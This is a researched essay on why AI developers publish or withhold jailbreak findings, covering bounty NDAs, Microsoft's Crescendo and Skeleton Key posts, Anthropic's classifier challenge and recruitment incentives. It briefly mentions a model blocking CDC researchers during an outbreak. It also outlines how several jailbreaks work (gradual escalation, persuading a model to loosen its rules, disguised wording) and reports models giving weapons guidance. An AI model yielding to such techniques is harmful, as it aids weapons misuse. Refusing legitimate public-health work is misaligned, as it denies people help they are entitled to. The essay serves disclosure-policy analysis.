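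DeepMind disputed this account. It said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to help its teams contribute to the field. It also said it followed a responsible disclosure policy for security flaws, according to *Shifting Tides*, a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us. Both accounts could be true, since a company can generally publish work on security flaws and still block a particular paper. The claim about the ChatGPT paper comes from unnamed people, and nobody outside the company can check why the paper didn't appear.

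Nicholas Carlini described the wider change under his own name in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), which explained why he was leaving DeepMind after seven years of research on the security of machine learning. He believed that research on flaws should be open by default, and thought DeepMind's leadership disagreed. He wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder, and that he had published his recent work only by forcing it through. He wrote this in March 2025, before the Financial Times article, so he wasn't repeating it. He kept the details of his complaints private. He was leaving for Anthropic, a competitor, which he praised for treating safety research as something to share, though he also wrote that nobody should ever trust a company completely.

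### What outsiders may publish

Carlini was an employee, so his employer could reasonably claim a say in what he published. Independent researchers who find jailbreaks have no employer but may still be unable to publish, because the main programmes for reporting jailbreaks require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared what the developers offered in August 2026:

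| Developer | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Apply to a bug bounty and sign an NDA | No publication without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | Submit to a programme open to anyone, unpaid and without an NDA | Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
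| OpenAI, for biological weapons | Apply to a bug bounty and sign an NDA | No publication without OpenAI's consent |
| Google | Use the feedback buttons or legal complaint form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Write to a safety email address | One report of a universal jailbreak got only an automated reply |
| Meta | Jailbreaks are outside its programme | None |

Barton-Cooper sent the report to SpaceXAI himself in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. Both authors look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from looser rules. But their quotation from OpenAI's bounty terms matches the company's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026): "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." They quote Anthropic's terms as forbidding participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved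 ones", without Anthropic's express consent.

The claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to send a jailbreak that could help with such weapons is a little too sweeping. Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty policy of May 2026 put jailbreaks out of scope but gave an email address for reporting them, though that is much less than a reporting programme. In the same policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three working days and to protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A researcher who breaks a model's safeguards can't be sure that the legal protection applies, because testing for harmful output may violate the developer's terms of use.

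Developers have serious arguments for secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons before it is fixed could help someone commit murder, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that NDAs address this danger. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google argues a reward programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks but still encourages researchers to report them. Outsiders who find a jailbreak in Gemini have no good way to report it and no NDA to stop them from posting it online.

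Secrecy is harder to defend once a jailbreak has been fixed. The developers could argue that publishing it would still help attackers, because it may work on another model or suggest a new variation. But if it works on another company's model, that company needs to know, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the bounty terms don't clearly allow the finder to tell it. Anthropic or OpenAI could pass the finding on through the Frontier Model Forum, but the finder would have no way of knowing whether they had, and companies outside the Forum might never hear of it.

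Anthropic's bug bounty policy has different terms for software flaws. It supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But researchers must still wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. A fixed embargo would let them publish after a set period without the company's confirmation. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

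### Why hacking got a more open channel

Anthropic announced its programme for hacking jailbreaks on 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5. The government had imposed those controls after the Amazon researchers' finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had discussed the finding with officials including the Treasury secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sherwood News. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and both belong to the Forum. Shortly after the order, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Under coordinated disclosure, the affected developer would get a written report and time to respond before anyone acted on the flaw.

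Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic opened a channel for hacking but kept the one for weapons closed. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Anthropic badly needed to show officials after the controls that it could handle reports of jailbreaks in Fable 5, and no comparable crisis had occurred over biology.

The subject matter could also explain some of the difference. Defenders routinely look for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic points out that security researchers have long thought responsible public disclosure does more good than harm. A defender who reads about a software flaw can install a patch, but nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way. That is a good reason to keep dangerous model outputs secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't publish a general account, without prompts or outputs,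 of a jailbreak the company has already fixed.

Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, an NDA would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also share their findings with governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearing house would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics on how long fixes took. In July 2026, academics at MIT, Stanford and other universities took a step in this direction with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT's existing process. The tool will work only if developers respond to the reports.

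Developers have some reasons to avoid disclosure. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could help someone who later sues the company for negligence, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this may be why some reports go unanswered. Published statistics would also let customers compare companies' repair times, which the companies can now keep private.

### Openness on the developer's terms

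Two days before OpenAI published its tests of Claude in August 2025, it opened applications for a biology bounty on GPT-5. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and put all findings under an NDA. OpenAI (2026) later doubled the reward to $50,000. The company was calling for laboratories to hold each other accountable while requiring the outsiders it paid to keep their findings confidential.

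Those positions conflict less than they seem to, because in both cases the developer decides what the public learns about its models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let each other test their models. Participants in a bounty let the company control publication in exchange for access and the chance of a reward. Members of the Forum share findings among themselves and choose what to release. Together, these practices form a norm of disclosure that developers control, and it serves users well when it speeds up repairs. It falls short of openness because outsiders make the findings most likely to embarrass a developer, and the developer can keep those private.

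Anthropic's record is mixed by this measure. It published an attack on its own models in 2024, let a rival test them in 2025, and in 2026 allowed anyone to report and eventually publish hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has not extended those terms to biological and chemical jailbreaks, whose risks it has called especially serious. OpenAI took a similar risk in the joint evaluation but has kept its biology bounty closed. To make openness the norm, either company could let researchers publish a general description of each jailbreak once the company has fixed the flaw, as software companies have long done.

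## Selling safety products and safer models

A company can make money from a jailbreak by selling a filter that blocks the attack or by marketing its own model as harder to break than a rival's. A company that sells filters would tend to publish attacks that work on every model, because these give customers a reason to put a filter around whichever model they use. A company that sells models benefits when customers hear that its own model resists attacks better than others, so it would tend to publish tests that its defences have mostly passed.

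Microsoft's 2024 publications fit the pattern of selling safety products, and Anthropic's 2025 publications fit that of selling safer models. This doesn't show whether either company would have published without the sales, because an honest warning can look much the same.

### Microsoft's filter and its two attacks

Microsoft hosts AI models from many companies on its cloud service, Azure, and sells protection for them there. Its jailbreak filter is older than both of the attacks it published. When Microsoft announced Prompt Shields in March 2024, it said the jailbreak filter had been available under another name since November 2023. Prompt Shields added a filter for malicious instructions hidden in documents and emails.

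| Date | What Microsoft released | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Jailbreak risk detection | Azure product |
| 22 February 2024 | PyRIT, a toolkit for attacking AI systems in order to test them | Free tool |
| March 2024 | Prompt Shields, the November filter renamed and extended | Azure product |
| 2 April 2024 | Crescendo | Research paper |
| 11 April 2024 | Crescendo | Blog post |
| 4 June 2024 | General guidance on jailbreaks | Blog post |
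| 26 June 2024 | Skeleton Key | Blog post |

Crescendo is a jailbreak that starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, building on the model's own replies. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) first tried it by hand on chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and it worked for nearly every forbidden task. They then built an automated version and gave it ten tries at each of 50 harmful tasks. It succeeded at least once on 49 with GPT-4 and on all 50 with Gemini Pro. Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking attack succeeded on 43 with GPT-4, though the researchers had to reconstruct it with fewer examples than Anthropic recommended.

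Russinovich and colleagues say they reported the attack to every affected company, including Microsoft, with worked examples and the automated tool, and waited three months before publishing. No company complained or asked for more time, and one worked with them to improve its filters. Their suggested fixes would suit any developer: remove harmful material from training data, train models on examples of the attack, and filter inputs and outputs. They also tested the attack against two published defences that remind the model to behave ethically, neither of which was an Azure product. They used Azure's content filter as one of several checks on whether replies were harmful, alongside Google's equivalent.

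The blog post that followed nine days later was more commercial. Microsoft linked to its new Azure tools in the opening paragraph. It recommended monitoring conversations with a separate AI system, an "AI Watchdog", and gave Azure AI Content Safety, the service that includes Prompt Shields, as its example. SC Media's headline, *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method*, put the defence ahead of the attack. In May the distributor Dicker Data reprinted the post in its news for Microsoft's resellers.

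Yet the most useful remedy in the post was free. Microsoft had found that showing its existing detectors the whole conversation, instead of only the latest message, greatly weakened the attack. Any company with a filter could have tried that the same week. Microsoft also admitted that standard filtering had missed Crescendo at first because no single message looked harmful. This was awkward for a company that had just launched a filter, but less so because it had an improvement to announce.

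Skeleton Key, which persuades a model to loosen its own rules, came out in a post that ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* dates to 26 June. In Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, the company named seven models from six other developers:

- Meta's Llama 3 70B
- Google's Gemini Pro
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o
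- Mistral Large
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus
- Cohere's Command R Plus

According to Microsoft, all seven models it listed complied fully with requests about subjects such as explosives and bioweapons. It had told their developers before publishing. None of the seven was Microsoft's own, though it had also updated the software behind its Copilot assistants. Microsoft also reported that GPT-4 mostly resisted, which was consistent with its commercial interests because it sold access to GPT-4 through Azure.

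Microsoft recommended four defences in the post, and for three of them it named an Azure service as the means or an example. The fourth was to write the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model, more carefully. Another section covers only Azure's security products. Microsoft gave no success rates for the individual models and did not compare its filter with anyone else's. The website DailyAI called the research "in part, an opportunity to market" Azure's new safety features, but agreed that it showed how easily simple attacks still worked.

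### What Microsoft gave away

Microsoft released PyRIT two months before the Crescendo post. The toolkit began in 2022 as scripts for the company's own red team, and it can attack models on other companies' services as well as on Azure. Microsoft said it was sharing the toolkit because this "raises all boats". It later added Crescendo and Skeleton Key to the toolkit, so rivals could test their own models against both attacks for free. Microsoft (2024) also published a general explanation of jailbreaks and how to reduce the risk from them, three weeks before the Skeleton Key post.

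Security software companies commonly give away a testing tool and charge for the fix. Someone who runs PyRIT will probably find that their chatbot can be broken, and will then want a filter. But they can also run PyRIT against a chatbot protected by Prompt Shields to see whether that filter works, so a company with a poor filter would be unwise to give the tool away.

### What a product mention can show

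A company that knows how to stop an attack ought to tell people how, even if that means mentioning a product it sells. Critics often conclude from such a mention that the company published the warning to sell the product. Leaving the product out would make the post look less self-interested but less useful to readers.

Naming a product may be only weak evidence that a jailbreak post is mainly meant to sell something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the posts from companies that already have a fix are mainly sales posts. If all of the sales posts and 90% of the honest warnings name the company's product, a product mention raises the probability that a post is mainly a sales post from 50% to about 53% (1 ÷ 1.9).

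A better test is whether readers can protect themselves without paying. If 80% of sales posts and 30% of honest warnings offer no remedy except the company's own products, and the two kinds of post are equally common, then a post offering no other remedy has about a 73% chance of being a sales post (0.8 ÷ 1.1). The Crescendo post does well on this test because it explained a free improvement that worked with anyone's detector. The Skeleton Key post does worse. Microsoft described each kind of defence in general terms, so a reader could look for an equivalent elsewhere, but it pointed only to its own products. This is slightly weaker evidence of a sales motive because a security blog written largely for Azure customers would naturally do that.

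Microsoft later used its research to sell products, too. The April 2024 post described Spotlighting, a technique for marking outside text so that a model doesn't mistake it for instructions. *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety*, a Microsoft sales page with customer testimonials, presents Spotlighting as a Prompt Shields feature announced at the company's 2025 developer conference. On the same page, Microsoft calls itself "a leader in identifying and mitigating prompt injection attacks", and it counts jailbreaks among these attacks. Finding attacks gives a company credibility as a seller of defences, and Microsoft would have gained that credibility whether or not anyone planned it in 2024.

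### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic builds its safety classifiers into Claude instead of selling them separately, so they have commercial value because they make Claude more attractive or allow Anthropic to sell it at all. Anthropic's policy allows it to release a model with dangerous abilities only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. When it announced its Constitutional Classifiers on 3 February 2025, Anthropic said it wanted better defences so that it could safely release more capable models.

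Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe the design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. AI models used this list to generate many example requests and answers, which the researchers translated, reworded and sometimes disguised as known jailbreaks. The team then trained one classifier to screen what users type and another to screen what Claude writes. The second reassesses the answer after every token and can stop it partway.

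The researchers first tested a prototype in a private bug bounty. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). None got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but the team traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

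That prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the team built a more practical version. Of 10,000 machine-generated attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the new classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Human experts had spent thousands of hours testing a version that customers would never use, while the version closer to release was tested with automated attacks. Readers could easily miss the difference. VentureBeat covered both results in one article, with a headline about blocking 95% of jailbreaks.

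The public challenge opened with the announcement and ran for a week. Anyone could try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, mostly by disguising the wording of requests and answers. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and classed another as borderline because its finder had to feed the model parts of an answer.

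Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of work by all participants, and had offered no prizes until the third day. This was cheap testing by commercial standards. In a week, the challenge drew nearly as many hours of work as the private bounty had in two months, and it found a universal jailbreak, which the private bounty had not. That supports Anthropic's stated reason for the challenge, which was to test the system under realistic conditions and improve it before release.

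Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment by running a second private bounty, but it promised on the first day to announce any successes, and the successful participants would have noticed if it hadn't. It published the result three days after the challenge closed. It also pointed out two things that had made the attackers' work easier: an automatic grader told participants when they were succeeding, and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. These points are fair, and they also make the result less worrying to potential Claude customers.

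Other companies found Anthropic's jailbreak challenge useful too. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for clients and managed the challenge, praised Anthropic as a leader in AI safety practice in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The reseller Carahsoft now offers the story as a HackerOne "Customer Success Story".

### How later launches used the results

Anthropic began using the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said in its announcement that tests before release suggested they could greatly reduce successful jailbreaks with moderate extra computing. It also said that they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks.

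When the challenge opened, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Anthropic's requirement does match the needs of someone building a weapon. Both points are reasonable, but "nobody found a universal jailbreak" is a much easier claim to make than "nobody got a dangerous answer", and a buyer may not notice the difference.

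By June 2026, claims of jailbreak resistance had become part of the sales pitch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards added. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners, so the safeguards allowed it to sell the technology to everyone else. ITPro quoted the company as saying that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the US government, UK AISI and other testers had also found none in thousands of hours of testing.

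Three days after the launch, the US government restricted the model because of a narrow jailbreak the Amazon researchers had found. Since Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone until 1 July. Its launch claim remained true but didn't cover the kind of failure that led to the withdrawal. Willison had made much the same complaint sixteen months earlier. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special, since weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws.

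Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the later Fable 5.1. That wording appears to draw on the severity scale it had begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so Anthropic's claim to buyers is now based on a scale it helped write.

Anthropic has also published less flattering results. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported further testing of the earlier classifier design, in which attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attackers estimated that they took 27 hours on average. The replacement design judges each answer together with the question that prompted it, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. An intermediate version survived the bounty, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with much effort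 and automated tools. The final version withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

Customers learned about the four jailbreaks from the same paper that introduced the better system. Disclosing flaws along with a fix is sensible security practice, and a company would also announce an upgrade this way. Still, Anthropic could have described the upgrade without the 27-hour figure, which makes its earlier product look weaker than the 2025 results had suggested.

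### Companies that say it openly

Security vendors also publish jailbreaks and openly link them to their products. In April 2024, the security firm Robust Intelligence (2024) included the Crescendo jailbreak in a monthly list of threats and said such research shaped how it evaluated and protected models on its platform. Cisco (2024), which bought the firm, now has the same text on its blog, with its own name in place of Robust Intelligence's.

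*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. They steered the conversation gradually, much as Crescendo had done two years before, and their success rates reached 88%. Cisco has no leading chatbot of its own, and each vulnerable model gives customers a reason to buy protection from a company like Cisco. That doesn't make the finding false, but a vendor is more likely to publish the attacks that worked than the attempts that failed.

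Vendors' reports, in which sales clearly matter, cover many companies' models but none of the publisher's own, and find nearly all of them vulnerable. Skeleton Key is similar, except that GPT-4 did well. Crescendo is less similar because Russinovich and colleagues counted Microsoft among the affected companies and published measurements that other researchers could check. Many-shot jailbreaking is the least similar because Anthropic mainly demonstrated the attack on its own model, Claude 2.0.

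A company can also have commercial reasons for giving a safety product away. In October 2025 OpenAI released two free safety classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller version, which read a company's written rules and judge whether a prompt or a reply breaks them. In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, Nolan (2025) reported doubts about whether OpenAI had done this purely for the common good. Anthropic's Claude had become popular with businesses partly because of its reputation for stronger safeguards. In July 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 32% of the business market and OpenAI had 25%. Giving away tools similar to Anthropic's classifiers could help OpenAI reduce Anthropic's advantage.

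The release had benefits and risks whatever the motive. David Krueger, who studies AI safety at the Mila institute, told Nolan that open classifiers would help attackers as well as defenders. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought determined jailbreakers would succeed anyway, so developers might as well have something to stop less determined ones. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected openness to produce stronger defences in the long run, and noted that giving tools to the community also made OpenAI look good.

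A reputation for strong safeguards can also lose a company sales. Constantin also reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A company that wanted only to please business customers might choose a looser filter and write about something other than its safeguards.

### With nothing to sell

A fair test of the sales motive is whether the company would have published with nothing to sell. Microsoft probably would have published the Crescendo paper even then. Academics regularly publish similar attacks without owning a product, the paper earned its authors professional credit, and it went on to the USENIX Security conference. Microsoft might also have announced the finding without tools to sell, but the blog, examples and links it chose for the post make more sense for a company with a new range of safety tools.

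Sales were more plausibly the deciding motive for Microsoft's post on Skeleton Key. Microsoft called the attack newly discovered, but it had already covered it briefly in a talk at its developer conference, so the full post had less new to report, and much of it was about Azure products. Without Prompt Shields, Microsoft would still have had a warning to give, but it would have been shorter and might have stayed in the conference talk.

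Testing and selling are hard to separate in the Constitutional Classifiers challenge, because the defence that outsiders attacked was also what Anthropic was publishing. Anthropic needed outsiders to test the system before it could rely on it, and it needed customers and others to believe the results, so both motives were probably necessary. Anthropic could have tested the system through a private bounty, and a company interested only in selling would have been foolish to let strangers attack its system for a week and then pay the winners.

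Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024, when it sold no filter that blocked the attack. Its classifiers didn't enter service until thirteen months later, so selling a filter was almost certainly not the deciding motive. Promoting Claude as the safer model could have been, but the main figures showed Claude failing, and customers would have had to infer that a company willing to admit this was careful in general. Sharma and colleagues later listed many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that their output classifier helps to stop. If Anthropic had waited ten months and published the attack together with the classifier, the warning would have been just as true, but many readers would have taken it for an advertisement.

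## Recruiting researchers

Companies publish research partly because many of the scientists they want to hire expect to publish, even though rivals can copy it and writing papers takes staff away from products. Anthropic had no filter to sell when it published many-shot jailbreaking, but it employed researchers who wanted other researchers to read their work.

Researchers may therefore write a jailbreak paper for the credit, or because they think the field should know about the jailbreak, and managers may approve it to keep those researchers. The paper can then appear without anyone planning it as a warning or an advertisement.

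### Freedom to publish as a form of pay

If scientists value publishing, they should accept lower salaries from employers who allow it. Comparing salaries can hide this trade-off because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom to publish. Suppose a strong candidate is offered $100,000 with freedom to publish and $110,000 without it, while a weaker candidate's only offer is $80,000 without it. The two jobs without freedom to publish average $95,000, so that freedom appears to raise pay, even though the strong candidate would have to give up $10,000 to get it.

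The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers that each person in a group of postdoctoral biologists had received. For a given biologist, employers that gave more room for science offered less money. This held when Stern left out offers from universities, so it didn't just reflect low academic pay. The result did depend on comparing each person's offers with one another, as one would expect if differences in ability were hiding the trade-off.

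Sauermann and Roach (2014), cited in *Why do firms publish* (Rotolo et al., 2022), a review of 164 studies of publishing by companies, found that companies are likely to pay researchers extra when they stop them from publishing. The extra pay is larger for researchers who trained at highly ranked institutions or consider themselves especially gifted, the people AI companies compete hardest to hire.

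In the review, 33.5% of studies discussed attracting and keeping researchers as a reason to publish, and 35.4% discussed access to outside knowledge. Fewer discussed reputation, patent strategy or sales. These percentages measure how often academics have raised each reason, which may differ from how much each matters to companies. Much of the research also concerns drug, biotechnology and chemical companies.

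Rotolo and colleagues describe other ways publishing helps a company manage its researchers. Papers let staff build a reputation and useful contacts, and well-known scientists attract others who want to work with them. Managers can also use papers to judge performance, which is otherwise difficult when few people in the company understand the work.

This gives the employer a reason to consider the authors' motives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a jailbreak would do a company 10 units of harm and bring 7 units of benefit. The company would normally refuse, because it would lose 3 units. But if refusing might lead an author to leave or demand a raise, and the company counts that risk as a loss of 4 units, it does better to approve the paper.

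### What AI companies let their researchers publish

AI researchers who join companies usually publish less. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on 42,000 AI researchers. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, and their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Pay at the top has risen especially fast. The highest-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001, after adjusting for inflation.

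Some of that money may compensate researchers for giving up publication, as Stern's result suggests. Most of it probably reflects how much AI skills are worth to companies, though Akcigit and colleagues' figures can't separate the two. A company that lets researchers publish offers something that many well-paid jobs lack and that may have become rarer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some evidence that companies made less AI research public in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind.

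The best evidence that hiring affects what AI companies publish comes from Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, which compares 200 million US job advertisements with 1.1 million publications. Companies that recruited more AI staff published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring. Because companies might do both when they expand into AI, Ahmed estimated the effect of hiring from differences in companies' exposure to AI, which should affect their need for AI staff without directly affecting how much they publish. He also found that companies tended to publish their less commercially valuable papers, which helped them recruit without giving rivals much.

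Jailbreak research suits that strategy. A company can describe an attack in detail without revealing how it trained its model or what data it used. Rivals can use the findings to protect their users, but they learn little that helps them build a better product. A jailbreak of the company's own model can still damage its reputation, which a measure of a paper's commercial value may not capture.

Publishing can also make it harder for a company to keep its staff. Wu (2024) studied people with computer science doctorates and found that industry researchers with a new paper changed employers more often than colleagues without one. A paper shows rivals who is good at the work. A company that publishes its jailbreak research to recruit researchers may therefore help a competitor hire the ones it already employs.

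### An attack paper as a credential

Anthropic did not list recruitment among its published reasons for releasing many-shot jailbreaking. This is only weak evidence that recruitment played no part, since few companies would say they had published an attack on their own product to attract job applicants.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" was useful to the people who wrote it. It has 34 authors, and Anthropic's April 2024 version lists affiliations including the universities of Toronto, Stanford and Harvard and two research organisations, the Vector Institute and Constellation. The academics among them needed publications for their careers, whatever Anthropic wanted from the project. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the paper, is a founder of Anthropic, so the authors and their employer can't be fully separated.

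The Anthropic paper later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading AI conference. The conference took place in December, eight months after Anthropic published the attack and even longer after it briefed its competitors, so anyone who needed an urgent warning already had it. Peer review may have made the measurements more trustworthy, which helps defenders, but a place at NeurIPS mostly matters for scientific credit.

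Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the Anthropic paper, lists it on his website. He says he tested open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, helped the lead author respond to reviewers, and was "very much a middle author". He copied his summary of the work from Anthropic's social media announcement. His publication list therefore advertises Anthropic's research in a small way, most likely to other researchers.

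Credit of this kind helps people get jobs. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted papers between 2017 and 2020 to ICLR, another leading AI conference, which makes public both accepted and rejected papers. They compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar referee scores and backgrounds. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years.

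The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Acceptance also raised their chance of moving to one of the conference's sponsors within three years by 10 percentage points, which suggests that companies sponsor these events partly to recruit. The top companies in the study were Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so the results may not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI.

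Miserocchi and colleagues measured how a paper benefits its author. A student who works on a company's jailbreak paper improves their chances with employers, including that company, which has already seen how they work. The company may hire the student even if the paper attracts no other applicants.

### Why Carlini moved

Nicholas Carlini's account of leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 shows how much freedom to publish can matter to someone who does this work. He objected to DeepMind's harder approval process and to its view of how papers should be written. He thought they should be written for scientists, without promotional language or the caution of a legal document.

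Freedom to publish explains Carlini's departure better than his choice of Anthropic. He wanted his next employer to allow it, but chose among those that did for other reasons. He had considered starting a security non-profit, which had several potential funders, and briefly considered a university post. Either would probably have given him more control over his publications than any AI company. He chose Anthropic mainly because he thought he could have the most influence at a company that trains large models, where he could affect their design before release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at supervising others, and a company job was easier to leave if it went badly.

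Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers, and they consistently told him they wanted to make the whole field safer. He didn't credit any Anthropic paper with persuading him. As he understood it, Anthropic published its safety research because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, but did not publish its work on training better models or designing products. Ahmed found a similar pattern, in which companies publish the work that reveals the least, though Carlini gave a moral reason for it.

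Carlini also admitted to receiving "some special treatment" and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. Less famous researchers would have less power to negotiate them and would have to rely more on the company's public record. Published jailbreak papers could matter more to them than to Carlini, because the papers show that the company has let its staff publish awkward results before.

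Carlini had planned to stay at Anthropic for a year. In June 2026, about fifteen months after he joined, Willison noted reports that Carlini was one of three Anthropic staff meeting the US Commerce Department about the export controls on Fable 5. Google's publication rules may have done more to bring him to Anthropic than any paper Anthropic published. Other researchers may decide differently, but his case shows that a rival's rules can help a company hire.

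Carlini also remarked that "a company doesn't want anything", and that what matters is what its people want and what its processes make easy or hard. He said Anthropic's process made safety papers easy to publish. If a company publishes such papers by default, nobody has to decide whether a particular jailbreak paper will attract recruits. Recruiting could then be a deciding motive for the policy but not for any single paper, and a reader who looked at papers one at a time would miss it.

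### Microsoft's alliance with outside researchers

A company can also get outside experts to work on attacks without hiring them. On 27 July 2026, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, head of Microsoft's AI red team, announced the External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Through the alliance, Microsoft funded AI safety and security research at 18 university laboratories on six continents. It is also building a network of specialists to attack AI systems in areas its own staff know less well, such as particular languages or regions.

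Microsoft's gifts to the 18 laboratories are small. Pistorius (2026) reported that the University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's research group. NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group, led by Sam Bowman and others. If all 18 received that sum, Microsoft spent $450,000, less than a quarter of what one researcher in the top 1% earned in industry in 2021.

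The money gives Microsoft contact with people it would struggle to hire, such as Bowman, a co-author of Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking paper. The announcement doesn't mention hiring, and Microsoft says it wants to strengthen independent research and build long-term links between universities and its security teams. Those links could still help it recruit, since students in these laboratories will learn that Microsoft is interested in their work.

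Microsoft attached no conditions to the gifts, so the laboratories can presumably publish what they find, including flaws in Microsoft's own models. Paid bug bounties give outsiders much less freedom. The terms for the specialists who test systems directly will matter more, because they are the most likely to find jailbreaks that embarrass Microsoft. The announcement doesn't specify whether they may publish.

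The alliance also helps Microsoft's public image. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* lists it among its efforts to understand AI risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* covered it as one of several announcements. Recruiting is at most one benefit, and $25,000 grants are cheap enough that Microsoft could have made them for any one of these benefits.

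### The missing study

No known study measures whether jailbreak papers help companies hire. Ahmed showed that the need to recruit leads companies to publish more AI papers, and Miserocchi and colleagues showed that publishing helps authors get jobs, but neither tested whether a company's publications attract applicants.

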